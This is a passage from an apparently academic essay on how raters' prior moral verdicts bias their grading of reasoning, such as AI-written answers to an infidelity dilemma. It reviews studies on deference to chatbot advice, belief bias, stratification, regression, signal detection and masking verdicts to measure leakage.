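Study 2 recorded a first verdict, which Study 1 had not done. Each of the 490 participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about selling a used car. Half then talked to a useful version of the chatbot and half to an absurd one, which told a participant whose teammates weren't pulling their weight to try daily interpretive dance and potted plants. All participants then returned to the test dilemma and read altruistic or egoistic advice from Study 1, which they believed the chatbot had just written.

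Verdicts moved by an average of 18.5 points, with 22.2 after egoistic advice and 14.8 after altruistic advice. These averages count the size of each move and ignore its direction. Some of the movement is probably drift, but no group answered twice without advice, so we can't tell how much. Drift alone can't explain the result, because the two kinds of advice pushed people in opposite directions. Among participants who had used the useful chatbot, the paper's statistical model implies an average shift of about 6 points towards altruism after altruistic advice and about 18 points towards egoism after egoistic advice.

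The effect is probably smaller for a typical dilemma. Landes and colleagues chose these two because the advice on them had worked well in Study 1, where only three of the six dilemmas showed a significant effect among people who thought an AI had written the advice.

On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the absurd chatbot's early advice at −33.4 and the useful chatbot's at 38.0. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in how far the two groups' judgments then moved. Even raters who distrust a source can't be relied on to keep it from influencing their verdicts while they read it.

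The first verdicts from Study 2 could also help explain the ratings. Participants again rated the chatbot's quality higher when its last piece of advice was altruistic. If that preference came mainly from people who had initially favoured the altruistic option, it would look like an agreement effect. The paper compares the ratings by the direction of the advice, not by participants' first verdicts, but the data are public, so someone could check. The test would be imperfect because participants rated the chatbot's quality in general.

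Study 3 examined whether people were responding to the reasons at all. The 663 participants used the useful chatbot and then read one of three versions of an egoistic recommendation. The first gave the reasons from the earlier studies. The second replaced the reasons with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The third gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200.

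When the recommendation came with no reasons, verdicts became 6.9 points more egoistic. The reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons, but the difference between these two conditions was not significant. With absurd reasons, verdicts became 6.9 points more altruistic. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this opposite effect and say it should be interpreted with caution. They conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as its justification contains no obvious warning sign.

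That conclusion depends partly on the quality of the good reasons, which were four sentences from GPT-4o defending breaking a promise for $100. A better argument might have moved people further than the bare recommendation did. But a study of a different kind of case gives the conclusion some support. Krügel and his co-authors (2026) used a sacrificial dilemma, in which someone must decide whether to harm one person to save others. Landes and colleagues report that people in that study who saw ChatGPT give a short justification were no more persuaded than people who saw only its recommendation.

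In rating studies, the change between the first and second verdicts is therefore a poor measure of reasoning quality. When asked directly, participants in Study 3 gave the chatbot the highest quality ratings after good reasons, lower ones after none and the lowest after absurd ones, but their verdicts showed no clear difference between good reasons and none. Noor, too, may have changed her verdict partly because X told her what Lena should do. A question asked only after she has seen the answer misclassifies her either way, but if she was deferring to X, her new agreement is weak evidence about the quality of X's reasoning.

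Wolff's Regensburg dissertation shows what a first verdict adds, because he recorded one in only some of his studies. In his third study, 361 people read advice from an AI and a human before deciding. When the two advisers agreed, the direction of their advice shifted decisions by about 24 points out of 100 in sacrificial dilemmas and 26 in everyday ones. When they disagreed, participants tended to follow the adviser they had rated as more helpful. With each additional point in the AI's helpfulness rating, the odds of following it roughly doubled. Helpful advice may have persuaded people, but they may also have rated an adviser as helpful because it recommended what they already wanted to do.

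In Wolff's fourth study, participants made a decision, read the advice and then decided again. They were much less likely to stick with their first choice when the advice opposed it, especially in everyday decisions and when they had first chosen to sacrifice someone for the greater number. How helpful they found the advice predicted whether they changed their minds. Agreement with their first choice can't explain why those who changed their minds found the advice helpful, so the result is closer to Noor's situation. But the study doesn't show whether they changed their minds because the advice seemed helpful or rated it as helpful because they had changed their minds. Wolff also varied the order between studies that differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a decision before showing the advice.

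Recording verdicts after the answer is shown also makes it hard to compare models over time. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known sacrificial dilemmas became more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with the total number of lives saved, from one version to the next. If a new model recommends the sacrifice and an old one opposed it, each answer will pull its readers towards its verdict. Two panels that started with identical opinions could then report different ones, and each would appear to agree with the model it rated.

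### Whether the first question changes the rating

Asking raters for a verdict first may change how they grade. They may want to stay consistent with the opinion they recorded, and so look harder for flaws in an answer that contradicts it. They may also take the question as a hint that their opinion is relevant to the grading. Either reaction would increase the agreement effect that the researcher is trying to measure. Asking first could also reduce the effect, since a rater who has already stated her opinion about Lena may find it easier to leave it out of the score.

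Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann looked for such an effect in the second of three experiments in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025). Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues describe the basic task in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (2024). Participants rate eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true". After rating all eight, they read one argument about each claim and grade its quality on a six-point scale. Half of the arguments support the claim and half oppose it.

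The first experiment followed this order and produced the large belief effect already described. In the second, half the participants graded the arguments before reporting any beliefs. Deans-Browne and Singmann suspected that the usual order had led people to think their beliefs were supposed to count. According to Hedrih, the results matched those of the first experiment, and the order did not seem to affect the ratings.

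This is the best available evidence that the first question is harmless, but it comes from political claims. Most American adults have had opinions on abortion or gun control for years, so asking for those opinions adds little to what they already think. Few raters will have considered whether Lena should tell her friend. They may form a verdict only because someone asks for one, and then read X and Y with that verdict in mind. If so, the question would matter more for new dilemmas than for familiar controversies.

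In the second experiment, participants who graded first gave their beliefs after reading the arguments, so the arguments could have influenced them, yet the results were much the same. Short arguments probably do little to change settled opinions on abortion. Landes and colleagues' participants shifted their opinions much more in a case about a laptop. The timing of the question therefore seems to matter most for cases new to the raters, including most of the dilemmas researchers write for language models.

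In theory, asking people for an interim judgment can change what they conclude by reversing the effect of the order in which they see the evidence. The belief-adjustment model, developed by the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, predicts that for short sequences of simple evidence, people who report a belief after each piece will give extra weight to the last piece, while people who report only at the end will give extra weight to the first.

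Burns, Pothos and White (2025) discuss this model in *Dwelling on the Bad*, which reanalyzes three earlier studies and adds two new experiments. They found that negative arguments and stimuli carried more weight than positive ones across a variety of tasks. If raters see more than one answer to Lena's case, a researcher should therefore vary the order of the answers and keep the number of questions between them constant. Otherwise Y, which lists reasons for not doing something, might gain or lose from its position. Neither the model nor the experiments directly address grades for reasoning, so they don't contradict Deans-Browne and Singmann's result.

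A researcher could test the effect of the first question directly by asking it of only a random half of the panel. The other half's prior verdicts would then be unknown, but the two halves could still be compared. In the rating model, agreement adds *A*(2*p* − 1) to X's lead over Y, and random assignment keeps *p*, the share who favour telling, about the same in both halves. With a 70 to 30 split, if the first question raised *A* from 1 point to 1.5, X's lead would grow from 0.4 to 0.6.

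If each rater grades only one answer and scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting such a small change at the usual 5% significance level would take about 1,800 raters in each of four groups, or roughly 7,000 in all. A less demanding approach is to collect everyone's verdicts on a long list of cases a month in advance. The researcher then asks half of the panel about Lena again just before they read the answer, and can estimate the agreement effect in both halves.

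Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to start with a question that requires little commitment, such as a slider with a confidence rating. Asking raters to defend their verdict in writing carries the risk already noted from Little and Nunnari's second study.

### What a recorded verdict leaves unchanged

In the third experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann recruited nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and replaced the earlier bad arguments with appeals to authority and inconsistent arguments. For example, one inconsistent argument for legal abortion combined the claims that the procedure is safe and protects women's health, that it treats inconvenient lives as disposable, and that women have a right to bodily autonomy.

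For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning participants rated the left-leaning version higher, and right-leaning participants rated the right-leaning version higher. Because the evidence was almost the same in both, its quality can't explain these preferences. The method resembles swapping, in which raters see the same reasoning with opposite verdicts. Participants also rated the inconsistent arguments above the appeals to authority, which surprised Deans-Browne because the inconsistent arguments made little sense on a careful reading.

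Clear instructions don't remove the effect either. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, repeated the task with 112 people and told them to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Participants again gave their beliefs first. Each step up the seven-point belief scale raised the quality rating by 0.20 points, or 1.2 points across the full scale. Good arguments scored only 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones.

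Claims that belief matters two or three times as much as quality are based on comparing the most committed supporters with the most committed opponents. Someone who leans slightly towards a claim and someone who leans slightly against it are two steps apart. In these figures, that is a difference of 0.4 points, which is less than the difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one. A panel with mild opinions about Lena may therefore show a much smaller agreement effect than a panel of activists. Researchers can tell which kind of panel they have only if they record how strong the verdicts are.

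Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues also tested whether readers rate arguments they agree with more highly because they recall supporting facts from elsewhere and give the argument credit for them. If so, these readers should later "recognise" supporting points that the argument never made. The researchers gave participants a surprise memory test with ten statements for each argument, only some of which had appeared in it. Beliefs did not affect memory in the same way for all the arguments, and seemed to matter only when the memory task was hard. False memories of extra support therefore don't appear to explain the higher ratings.

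The participants in this replication, like those in the first experiment, all stated their beliefs before reading an argument, and their ratings still followed those beliefs. Prior-first recording measures the agreement effect but does not remove it. In Lena's case, X still beats Y when everyone records a verdict first, but the researcher can now see that raters who already thought Lena should tell scored X a point higher than the others did.

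## Comparing raters who agree with raters who disagree

Once raters have recorded their verdicts on Lena's case, a researcher can stratify by agreement, which means analysing the scores separately for raters who already shared an answer's verdict and raters who did not. Stratifying takes no extra work from the raters, and it can reverse the ranking of two answers.

### How the ranking can reverse

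Suppose that in a new panel of 100 people, 80 think Lena should tell her friend and 20 think she should keep quiet. Each person scores both answers from 1 to 7.

| | X ("tell her") | Y ("don't tell her") | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 raters who favour telling | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| 20 raters who favour silence | 3.5 | 6.5 | −3.0 |
| Plain average of all 100 | 5.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| Average with both groups counted equally | 4.75 | 5.25 | −0.5 |

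X leads by one point in the plain average, but four fifths of the scores come from people who already thought Lena should tell. If both groups count equally, Y leads by half a point. Equal weighting estimates the average score an evenly split panel would have given, and in the simple rating model an even split cancels the agreement effect.

Neither average shows that the two groups disagree about which answer is better argued. Researchers should publish all four group scores so that readers can see the disagreement and apply other weights.

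### Two differences and three unknowns

Equal weighting cancels the agreement effect only if the effect is the same size in both groups. Let *D* be the quality of X's reasoning minus the quality of Y's. Let *T* be the agreement effect among raters who favour telling, and *S* the effect among raters who favour silence. The scores give two equations:

*D* + *T* = 2.0

*D* − *S* = −3.0

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. Subtracting the second from the first shows that *T* and *S* add up to 5, so the average effect is 2.5 points. But the scores don't determine how those 5 points divide between the groups, and the ranking of X and Y depends on that division.

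| Effect among raters who favour telling (*T*) | Effect among raters who favour silence (*S*) | X's quality minus Y's (*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +2.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −3.0 |

Y is better by half a point if the effects are equal, but X is better by half a point if they are 1.5 and 3.5. A larger panel would measure the +2.0 and the −3.0 more precisely but would not help choose between the rows.

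The panel's four averages are not enough to show whose reasoning is better. In the simple model, raters add points when they share a verdict and do nothing when they don't. On that assumption, the averages from opponents give the true quality, which is 3.5 for X and 4.0 for Y, so Y is better by 0.5. But raters may also take points off for a verdict they dislike. Suppose X's reasoning is worth 4.5 and Y's 4.0. Raters who favour telling add 1.5 to X and leave Y alone, while raters who favour silence take 1 off X and add 2.5 to Y. The four averages are the same as before, but X is now better by 0.5.

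The researcher can still narrow the range by assuming that neither group marks an answer down for sharing its verdict, which puts *D* between −3 and +2. X is better reasoned only if *S* is more than one and a half times *T*. Anyone who claims that Y is better reasoned is therefore assuming that *S* is below that threshold, and a critic could challenge this by arguing that people with a minority view of infidelity hold it more strongly.

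Published data have the same ambiguity. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* describes an experiment in which believers and sceptics about the harm of violent video games each rated two studies, one that found an effect and one that didn't. Believers gave the positive study 4.71 and the other 3.21, a difference of +1.50. Sceptics gave them 3.36 and 4.15, or −0.79. If the two studies were equally good, agreement affected believers' ratings nearly twice as much as sceptics'. If agreement affected both groups' ratings equally, by about 1.15 points, the positive study was better by about 0.36 points.

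Some evidence suggests that the effects are often unequal. *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* (Jirschitzka, Kimmerle and Cress, 2016) reports four studies on two topics, free online courses and learning with mobile devices. Participants rated the persuasiveness of six arguments that ranged from strongly against to strongly in favour. Their attitudes affected their ratings of all the arguments in favour, and the effect grew as the arguments became more extreme. The arguments against showed no such clear pattern.

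If "tell her" counts as the argument in favour, the same asymmetry would make *T* larger than *S*, and Y's lead would be more than half a point. But someone could just as well describe the choice as whether Lena should keep the secret, which would make Y the argument in favour. Persuasiveness is also different from reasoning quality. The studies give good reason to doubt that the effects are equal, but a researcher can't use them to determine which is larger in Lena's case.

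### What else separates the two groups

Raters' views on infidelity are not assigned by an experimenter, so raters who think Lena should keep quiet may differ from the others in other ways. They may be older, or may once have accused someone wrongly. They may also value caution in any argument, and Y is the more cautious answer because it points out that Lena may know only part of the story. Such raters might score Y higher even if they had never formed a view about Lena. Stratifying would count this difference in standards as an agreement effect.

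A rater's political and religious outlook could influence both their verdict and their score. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, built a dataset to compare the effects of a debater's language with those of the reader's political and religious ideology. They found that prior beliefs connected with ideology mattered more for persuasion than language did. This result applies only indirectly to grades for reasoning, because they studied who was persuaded. It does suggest recording raters' ideology along with their verdicts and then comparing people of similar outlook who disagree about Lena, though this would control only for the traits that were measured.

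Stratifying also works badly when nearly everyone agrees. If 97 of 100 raters want Lena to tell, an equally weighted average of the two groups gives the other three raters half the weight. That average is only about as precise as one from 12 evenly split raters, assuming scores vary equally within both groups. Those three may not actually disagree with the majority. If four of the 100 raters click at random, about two of them will land in the smaller group. For an answer that recommends driving a family out of town, the few raters who agree with it may be careless, joking or unusual in ways that affect everything they grade.

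### Adjusting for belief with regression

Sorting raters into two groups also discards the slider's record of how strong their views are. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* calls the split into believers and sceptics standard procedure in its literature. Jirschitzka and colleagues object to such splits on statistical and theoretical grounds.

The loss can change the result. Suppose the 80 raters who favour telling hold that view weakly, with an average slider position of +15, and the 20 who favour silence hold theirs strongly, at −35. If the agreement effect grows in proportion to the strength of the view, the 5 points divide in the ratio 15 to 35. *T* is 1.5 and *S* is 3.5, so X is better by half a point.

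A regression reaches the same result by fitting a line to all the raters' scores:

X's score minus Y's = *D* + *k* × slider position

The line passes through +2.0 at +15 and −3.0 at −35, so it rises by 0.1 for each point on the slider. At zero, where a rater favours neither verdict, it predicts a lead of 0.5 for X. Equal weighting therefore favours Y and regression favours X, even though both use the same scores. Regression assumes a straight line instead of equal effects. This assumption is easier to check, because the researcher can look at raters who chose positions near zero. If those raters prefer Y, either the line is wrong for them or people without a view on Lena judge arguments differently from people with one.

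Stanovich and West (1997) used regression differently, with an outside standard of quality. Their Argument Evaluation Test presents 23 short disputes. In one item, reproduced in the online forum discussion *How to test rationality?*, Dale thinks the government should keep developing a fuel-efficient jet engine because it could save $1.5 billion in ten years. A critic replies that finishing the project will cost more than $2 billion. Dale answers that the government has already invested $4 billion and that stopping would waste that money. Participants accept the factual claims as true and rate Dale's last reply on a four-point scale from very weak to very strong.

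The procedure has four steps:

1. Participants record how far they agree with a position on each topic.
2. They rate Dale's rebuttals.
3. Eight experts rate the same rebuttals, and the median of their ratings becomes the standard.
4. The researchers run a regression on each participant's ratings.

In simplified form, the regression is:

participant's rating = *a* + *b* × experts' rating + *c* × prior belief + error

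The weight *b* measures how closely a participant's ratings follow the experts' when belief is held constant, which statisticians call partialling out belief. The weight *c* measures how closely the ratings follow the participant's own opinions when the experts' rating is held constant. Suppose the experts give two rebuttals the same score, and a participant rates their agreement as 4 for the first position and 1 for the second. If *c* is 0.3, the regression predicts that the participant will score the first rebuttal 0.9 points higher.

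In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby (2016) report Stanovich and West's finding that the experts' ratings and the participants' beliefs each helped to explain the scores. Participants who followed the experts more closely were less influenced by their own beliefs.

The jet engine item shows that disagreement with the experts doesn't always come from opinion. The experts' median rating was 1.5 and the participants' average was 1.93, according to a passage from the original paper quoted in *How to test rationality?*. On average, the participants were neutral about the project, so they had little reason to favour Dale. Some probably missed the flaw in his reply, which is that the $4 billion is gone whether or not the project continues.

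An outside standard supplies the information missing from Lena's case. If a trusted panel judged X and Y equally well reasoned, *D* would be 0, and the agreement effects would have to be 2 and 3. The reliability of this result depends on how reliable the panel's judgments are.

### Whether the experts had verdicts of their own

Stanovich and West called the experts' median an "objective index" of argument quality, in a passage also quoted in *How to test rationality?*. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* also describes the expert judgments as the test's objective measure. Yet the topics include capital punishment and gun control, and the experts presumably had opinions on these too.

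A median stops one eccentric expert from moving the standard, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of the experts share. Suppose a rebuttal in defence of capital punishment deserves a 3. Six of the eight experts oppose capital punishment and give it a 2, while the other two give it a 3, so the median is 2. A participant who supports capital punishment and fairly gives the rebuttal a 3 will then appear to have added a point out of loyalty, while an opponent who unfairly gives it a 2 will appear perfectly accurate.

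If the same thing happens on many topics, *c* partly measures how far a participant's politics differ from the experts'. Controlling for the participants' beliefs can't correct this, because the bias is in the standard.

Experts also disagree about quality. One contributor to the forum discussion points out that some items received a median of 2.5, which means some experts called the rebuttal weak and others called it strong. The same contributor thinks the jet engine rebuttal is a plain fallacy and deserves a 1. If so, a higher rating would be a mistake about reasoning, and recruiting experts with different politics wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

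Stanovich later re-examined studies that used another measure, a questionnaire on open-minded thinking, after finding that religious people scored surprisingly low on it. He told The College Fix that he wanted to correct a possible error in research he had helped produce. The paper's title, *The need for intellectual diversity in psychological science*, suggests that he saw the researchers' similar outlooks as part of the problem.

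The danger is greater for moral answers than for jet engines. Ethicists will have views about Lena, and one who thinks she should keep quiet may find X shallow for that reason. A researcher who uses experts as the standard should record their verdicts first, just as for other raters, and recruit from both sides. Another option is to write arguments whose quality is known in advance, for example by giving some of them a reason irrelevant to the conclusion.

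### Separating discernment from leniency

A rater who gives high scores to arguments on her own side may be unable to see their flaws, or she may see the flaws and pass the arguments anyway. Psychologists have a method for distinguishing these cases, which they use to study belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems true. For example, people may accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" even though the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

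The method comes from signal detection theory, which researchers also use to study whether people can hear a faint tone. Each argument seems more or less strong to the rater, who accepts it if it seems stronger than some cutoff. The analysis needs two proportions: the hit rate, which is the share of good arguments the rater accepts, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of bad arguments the rater accepts. They give two measures:

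*d′* = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false alarm rate)

*C* = −[*Z*(hit rate) + *Z*(false alarm rate)] / 2

*Z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means the rater is better at telling good arguments from bad, and a lower *C* means the rater is more lenient.

In an example from Wolfe and Kurby, one person accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones, and another accepts 60% and 20%. Both have a *d′* of 1.09, so they are equally discerning. Their values of *C* are −0.29 and 0.29, so the first is more lenient. A rater in Lena's case could behave like the first person when reading arguments for telling and like the second when reading arguments for silence.

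Results in *More than true or false* follow a similar pattern, although its participants judged whether scientific claims were true rather than grading arguments. The last two columns below come from applying the formulas to the reported percentages.

| Claims | Said yes to true claims | Said yes to false claims | *d′* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the reader's beliefs | 86% | 60% | 0.83 | −0.67 |
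| Neutral | 78% | 46% | 0.87 | −0.34 |
| Inconsistent with the reader's beliefs | 59% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.16 |

Readers were about equally good at telling true claims from false ones in all three cases. What changed was how readily they said yes.

Subtracting one percentage from the other can be misleading. A rater with a *d′* of 1 and a middling cutoff accepts 69% of good arguments and 31% of bad ones, a gap of 38 points. If the same rater becomes more lenient, the figures might be 93% and 69%, a gap of 24 points. Judging by the gap alone, the rater would seem to have become less discerning, although *d′* is still 1.

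*The neural correlates of belief bias* recounts how Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) showed that this kind of problem affected research on belief bias. They found that the usual analysis was inappropriate and that believable conclusions made people more willing to call an argument valid. Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000) had proposed a different model, in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses. The two models predict different patterns of answers as people become more willing to say "valid", and psychologists have argued about which fits the data better.

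Wolfe and Kurby believed they were the first to use signal detection to study everyday arguments. Students completed a survey in the first two weeks of a semester, saying whether they believed that spanking is effective discipline and that television violence causes real violence. In the first experiment, 40 students with firm views on both topics judged one-sentence arguments. Half of the arguments had a relevant reason. The other half had an irrelevant one, as in the argument that television violence is harmless because violent programmes contain mostly males. The students only had to decide whether the reason supported the claim.

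When the students believed the claim, they were more willing to accept both sound and unsound arguments, but they were no better or worse at telling them apart. With only 40 students, the experiment could have missed a small difference in this ability. A second experiment with 118 students gave similar results, and students without firm views were no better than the rest at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. This suggests that replacing opinionated raters with neutral ones in a rating study would change their leniency more than their ability to spot a bad argument.

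Belief in a claim was more closely related to leniency towards arguments for it than towards arguments against it. In the second experiment, the correlations were −0.42 and 0.24 for spanking and −0.30 and 0.14 for television violence, and the last wasn't statistically significant. The signs differ because believers are more lenient towards arguments for the claim and stricter towards arguments against it. Wolfe and Kurby didn't set out to compare the sizes of these correlations, but the difference resembles Jirschitzka and colleagues' asymmetry and is another reason not to assume that agreement effects are equal.

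A low *C* has two possible explanations. Raters may knowingly or unknowingly apply a lower standard to conclusions they like, or arguments for those conclusions may seem stronger to them. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, favour the first explanation for formal logic puzzles. Their conference paper, *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, describes two experiments in which people judged whether arguments were valid and how confident they were. Training raters to use one standard for both sides might help if the first explanation also holds for moral answers, but it would probably do less if arguments for telling seem stronger to people who think Lena should tell.

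Leniency may not be the full explanation when raters take their time. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, Trippas and colleagues (2013) found that belief also affected accuracy when people of higher cognitive ability worked on complex puzzles with no time limit. Careful raters reading a long moral answer are in a similar position.

In Lena's case, a researcher also can't calculate the signal detection measures *d′* or *C* from X and Y alone, because both need many arguments of known quality on each side. These measures describe the raters and don't rank the two answers, so they are useful for choosing or training a panel before it sees X and Y.

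The choice of statistical model can change the conclusion too. In 2023, Deans-Browne and Singmann found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling political arguments apart, but only after reducing the six-point ratings to two categories and applying signal detection. A linear mixed model, which treats each step on the rating scale as the same size, showed no evidence of this in the same data. The direction of the finding surprised the researchers, because believable conclusions can make people less discerning in studies of formal logic.

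One suggested explanation for the models' disagreement is that signal detection allows for a curved relationship. For example, after conversion to *Z*, a rise from 50% to 70% acceptance adds 0.5 to *d′*, while an equal rise from 79% to 99% adds 1.5. Reducing six ratings to two categories also discards the difference between a 4 and a 6. Anyone claiming that committed raters are better or worse judges of moral reasoning should choose the model before collecting the scores, then check whether the other model leads to the same conclusion.

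## Hiding the verdict from the rater

Stratification and regression work on scores that raters' agreement with the verdict has already influenced. A researcher can instead try to keep raters' opinions out of the scores by masking, which means leaving the verdict out of the text that raters grade. A rater who doesn't know whether an answer tells Lena to speak or to keep quiet can't give it credit for reaching the verdict the rater prefers.

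Masking takes three forms:

- Deleting the verdict. The researcher cuts every sentence that states what Lena should do, and raters grade the rest.
- Revealing the verdict late. Raters grade the reasoning and lock in their scores. Only then do they see the verdict and answer any questions that depend on it.
- Grading against criteria that name no verdict. Raters check the answer against a list of items that an answer on either side could meet, such as "considers whether Lena may have misread what she saw".

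Raters who are given criteria can still read the verdict in the answer, so criteria alone don't make a protocol verdict-blind. Narrow questions are meant to leave little room for the rater's opinion.

### Results-blind peer review

Some academic journals similarly ask reviewers to judge a study before they know what it found, because a reviewer who sees an impressive result may forgive a weak method. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a pilot of this late-reveal form of masking at *BMC Psychology*, in which editors and reviewers would first assess each manuscript on its rationale and methods alone. *The Scientist* described the pilot as the opening phase of the first randomised trial of the process, with reviewers seeing the results and discussion only at the end.

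Another journal, *Comparative Political Studies*, piloted results-free review in 2015. Findley, Jensen and colleagues, who edited the resulting special issue, invited manuscripts that didn't mention their results, received 19 and published three (*Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, 2016). According to *Results Free Review* (2016), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the pilot, authors could send either a plan for a study or a finished study with the results removed, and referees put a lot of effort into assessing theory and research design.

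Hiding the results also changed what reviewers rewarded. In a 2016 Retraction Watch interview, *We’re blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?*, Findley said that work without a strong theory stood little chance because referees kept asking for tests of important hypotheses. Reviewers and authors found it very hard to agree on what a null finding would be worth, so they were still thinking about possible results even though the manuscripts contained none.

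We can't tell from the pilot how much hiding the results changed reviewers' decisions. To measure that, the editors would have had to send the same manuscripts, with results included, to a second group of reviewers.

Hiding a study's result is also easier than hiding the verdict of a moral answer. The same experiment could have produced either result, so its methods section can be written without revealing which one occurred. The writer of a moral answer usually picks and weighs considerations to reach a particular verdict, and those choices can still reveal the verdict after it is removed from the text.

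### How reasoning gives its verdict away

Leakage is the extent to which raters can infer a masked verdict from the reasoning that remains. Here is a four-sentence answer to Lena's case:

1. Lena's friend believes the man she is about to marry is faithful, and she is wrong.
2. If she learns the truth now, she can still call off the wedding or decide to go ahead.
3. Hearing it from Lena may strain the friendship for a while, but that is a small price compared with a marriage that begins with a lie.
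4. Lena should tell her.

Deleting the fourth sentence does almost nothing to hide the verdict. The third describes the downside of telling as small, so nobody will think the answer recommends silence. If the researcher deletes that sentence too, the first two still give only reasons to tell.

The researcher could instead rewrite the third sentence to say that telling may strain the friendship and that silence may let a marriage begin with a lie. This hides the verdict better, but it removes the weighing of one harm against the other, which is part of what raters are supposed to grade.

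People are good at telling which side a short argument takes. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) collected arguments of 8 to 36 words on controversial topics and asked annotators which side each one took and whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 on the side but only 0.1 on the recommendation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

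One argument for banning the sale of violent video games to minors was that the games are harmful, less fun and exclude "softer souls". It didn't mention a ban, but at least 80% of annotators agreed on which side it took. The overall figure of 0.69 probably overstates leakage, though, because Toledo and colleagues didn't mask the arguments, some of which included explicit verdicts, and discarded annotators who often got the side wrong.

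Software can also recover verdicts. *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2022) used BERT, an early language model, to predict which verdict a comment advocated on r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Its accuracy was 86%, compared with 89% for the best earlier result. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) also concludes that a model can learn the language of moral judgment from the forum's text. Commenters there often type a code for their verdict, such as "NTA" for "not the asshole", and any codes left in the text would make the task much easier. Accuracy also looks better when most comments give the same verdict. Still, a classifier would be a cheap way to find the answers that most clearly reveal their verdicts before recruiting raters.

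### Measuring leakage

To measure leakage, a researcher shows the masked answer to a group of readers and asks them to guess whether the original said "tell her" or "don't tell her". The raters shouldn't be in this group, because being asked to guess would make them look for the verdict.

Some correct guesses will be luck. If a share *k* of the readers can tell and the rest guess at random, then

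share correct = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 2

so *k* is twice the share correct, minus 1. If 85% guess correctly, about 70% can tell. In the panel of 80 and 20 raters, sharing an answer's verdict was worth 2.5 points on average. If only 70% of raters can tell what the verdict is, the agreement effect shrinks to 70% of 2.5, which is 1.75 points.

| Readers who guess correctly | Readers who can tell | Agreement effect that remains |
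|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 75% | 50% | 1.25 |
| 85% | 70% | 1.75 |
| 95% | 90% | 2.25 |

Masking therefore has to work very well to make much difference. To reduce the effect to half a point, the researcher needs a text from which readers can guess the verdict only slightly better than chance.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Readers who can't tell are equally likely to guess either verdict. If 70% of them guess "tell her" because it is common advice, 85% correct on X means that only half of the readers can tell. Testing masked answers on both sides and averaging the results corrects for this, provided both answers leak equally.
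- Raters infer the verdict as often as the guessers do. They may do so less often because nobody has asked them to, or more often because they read more closely.
- Raters who infer the verdict react as strongly as if they had read it.
- The agreement effect is the same size among people who can tell and people who can't. Raters with strong views may both notice an answer's side sooner and react to it more, in which case more than 1.75 points would remain.

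The result is the same if some raters guess wrongly. Suppose every rater acts on a best guess, so that 85% react to the right verdict and 15% to the wrong one. The wrong guesses partly cancel the right ones, and the effect is 2.5 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 1.75.

With 100 readers, the 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the remaining effect could be between 1.4 and 2.1 points. Asking the raters themselves to guess after grading would add information, but relying on their guesses is risky because a rater who liked the reasoning may assume it came from her own side.

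### What masking costs

Raters who can't see the verdict can't judge whether the reasoning supports it. Suppose the four-sentence answer had ended with "So Lena should say nothing." Raters would give the first three sentences the same masked score as before, although the full answer would now contradict itself.

Revealing the verdict late solves part of this problem. Raters first grade how well the answer identifies and weighs the considerations, then see the verdict and grade how well the reasoning supports it. The researcher should report the two scores separately, because raters can still inflate the second score when they like the verdict.

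Masking also hides some verdicts better than others. The verdict will be harder to guess when an answer considers both sides fairly before choosing one than when it argues for one side throughout. Suppose two equally well-reasoned answers both recommend telling. After masking, readers might guess the verdict correctly 95% of the time for the answer that argues for one side and 55% of the time for the answer that considers both.

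In the panel where 80% favour telling, suppose raters add 2.5 points whenever they think an answer agrees with them. Without masking, each answer gains an average of 2 points. With masking, the decisive answer gains about 1.9 and the even-handed answer about 1.3, so masking creates a 0.6-point gap between two answers that would otherwise have tied. If both answers recommended silence, the even-handed one would score higher by the same amount, because fewer raters would realise they disagreed with it.

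A researcher should therefore measure leakage for every answer. An average for the whole set could conceal exactly this problem.

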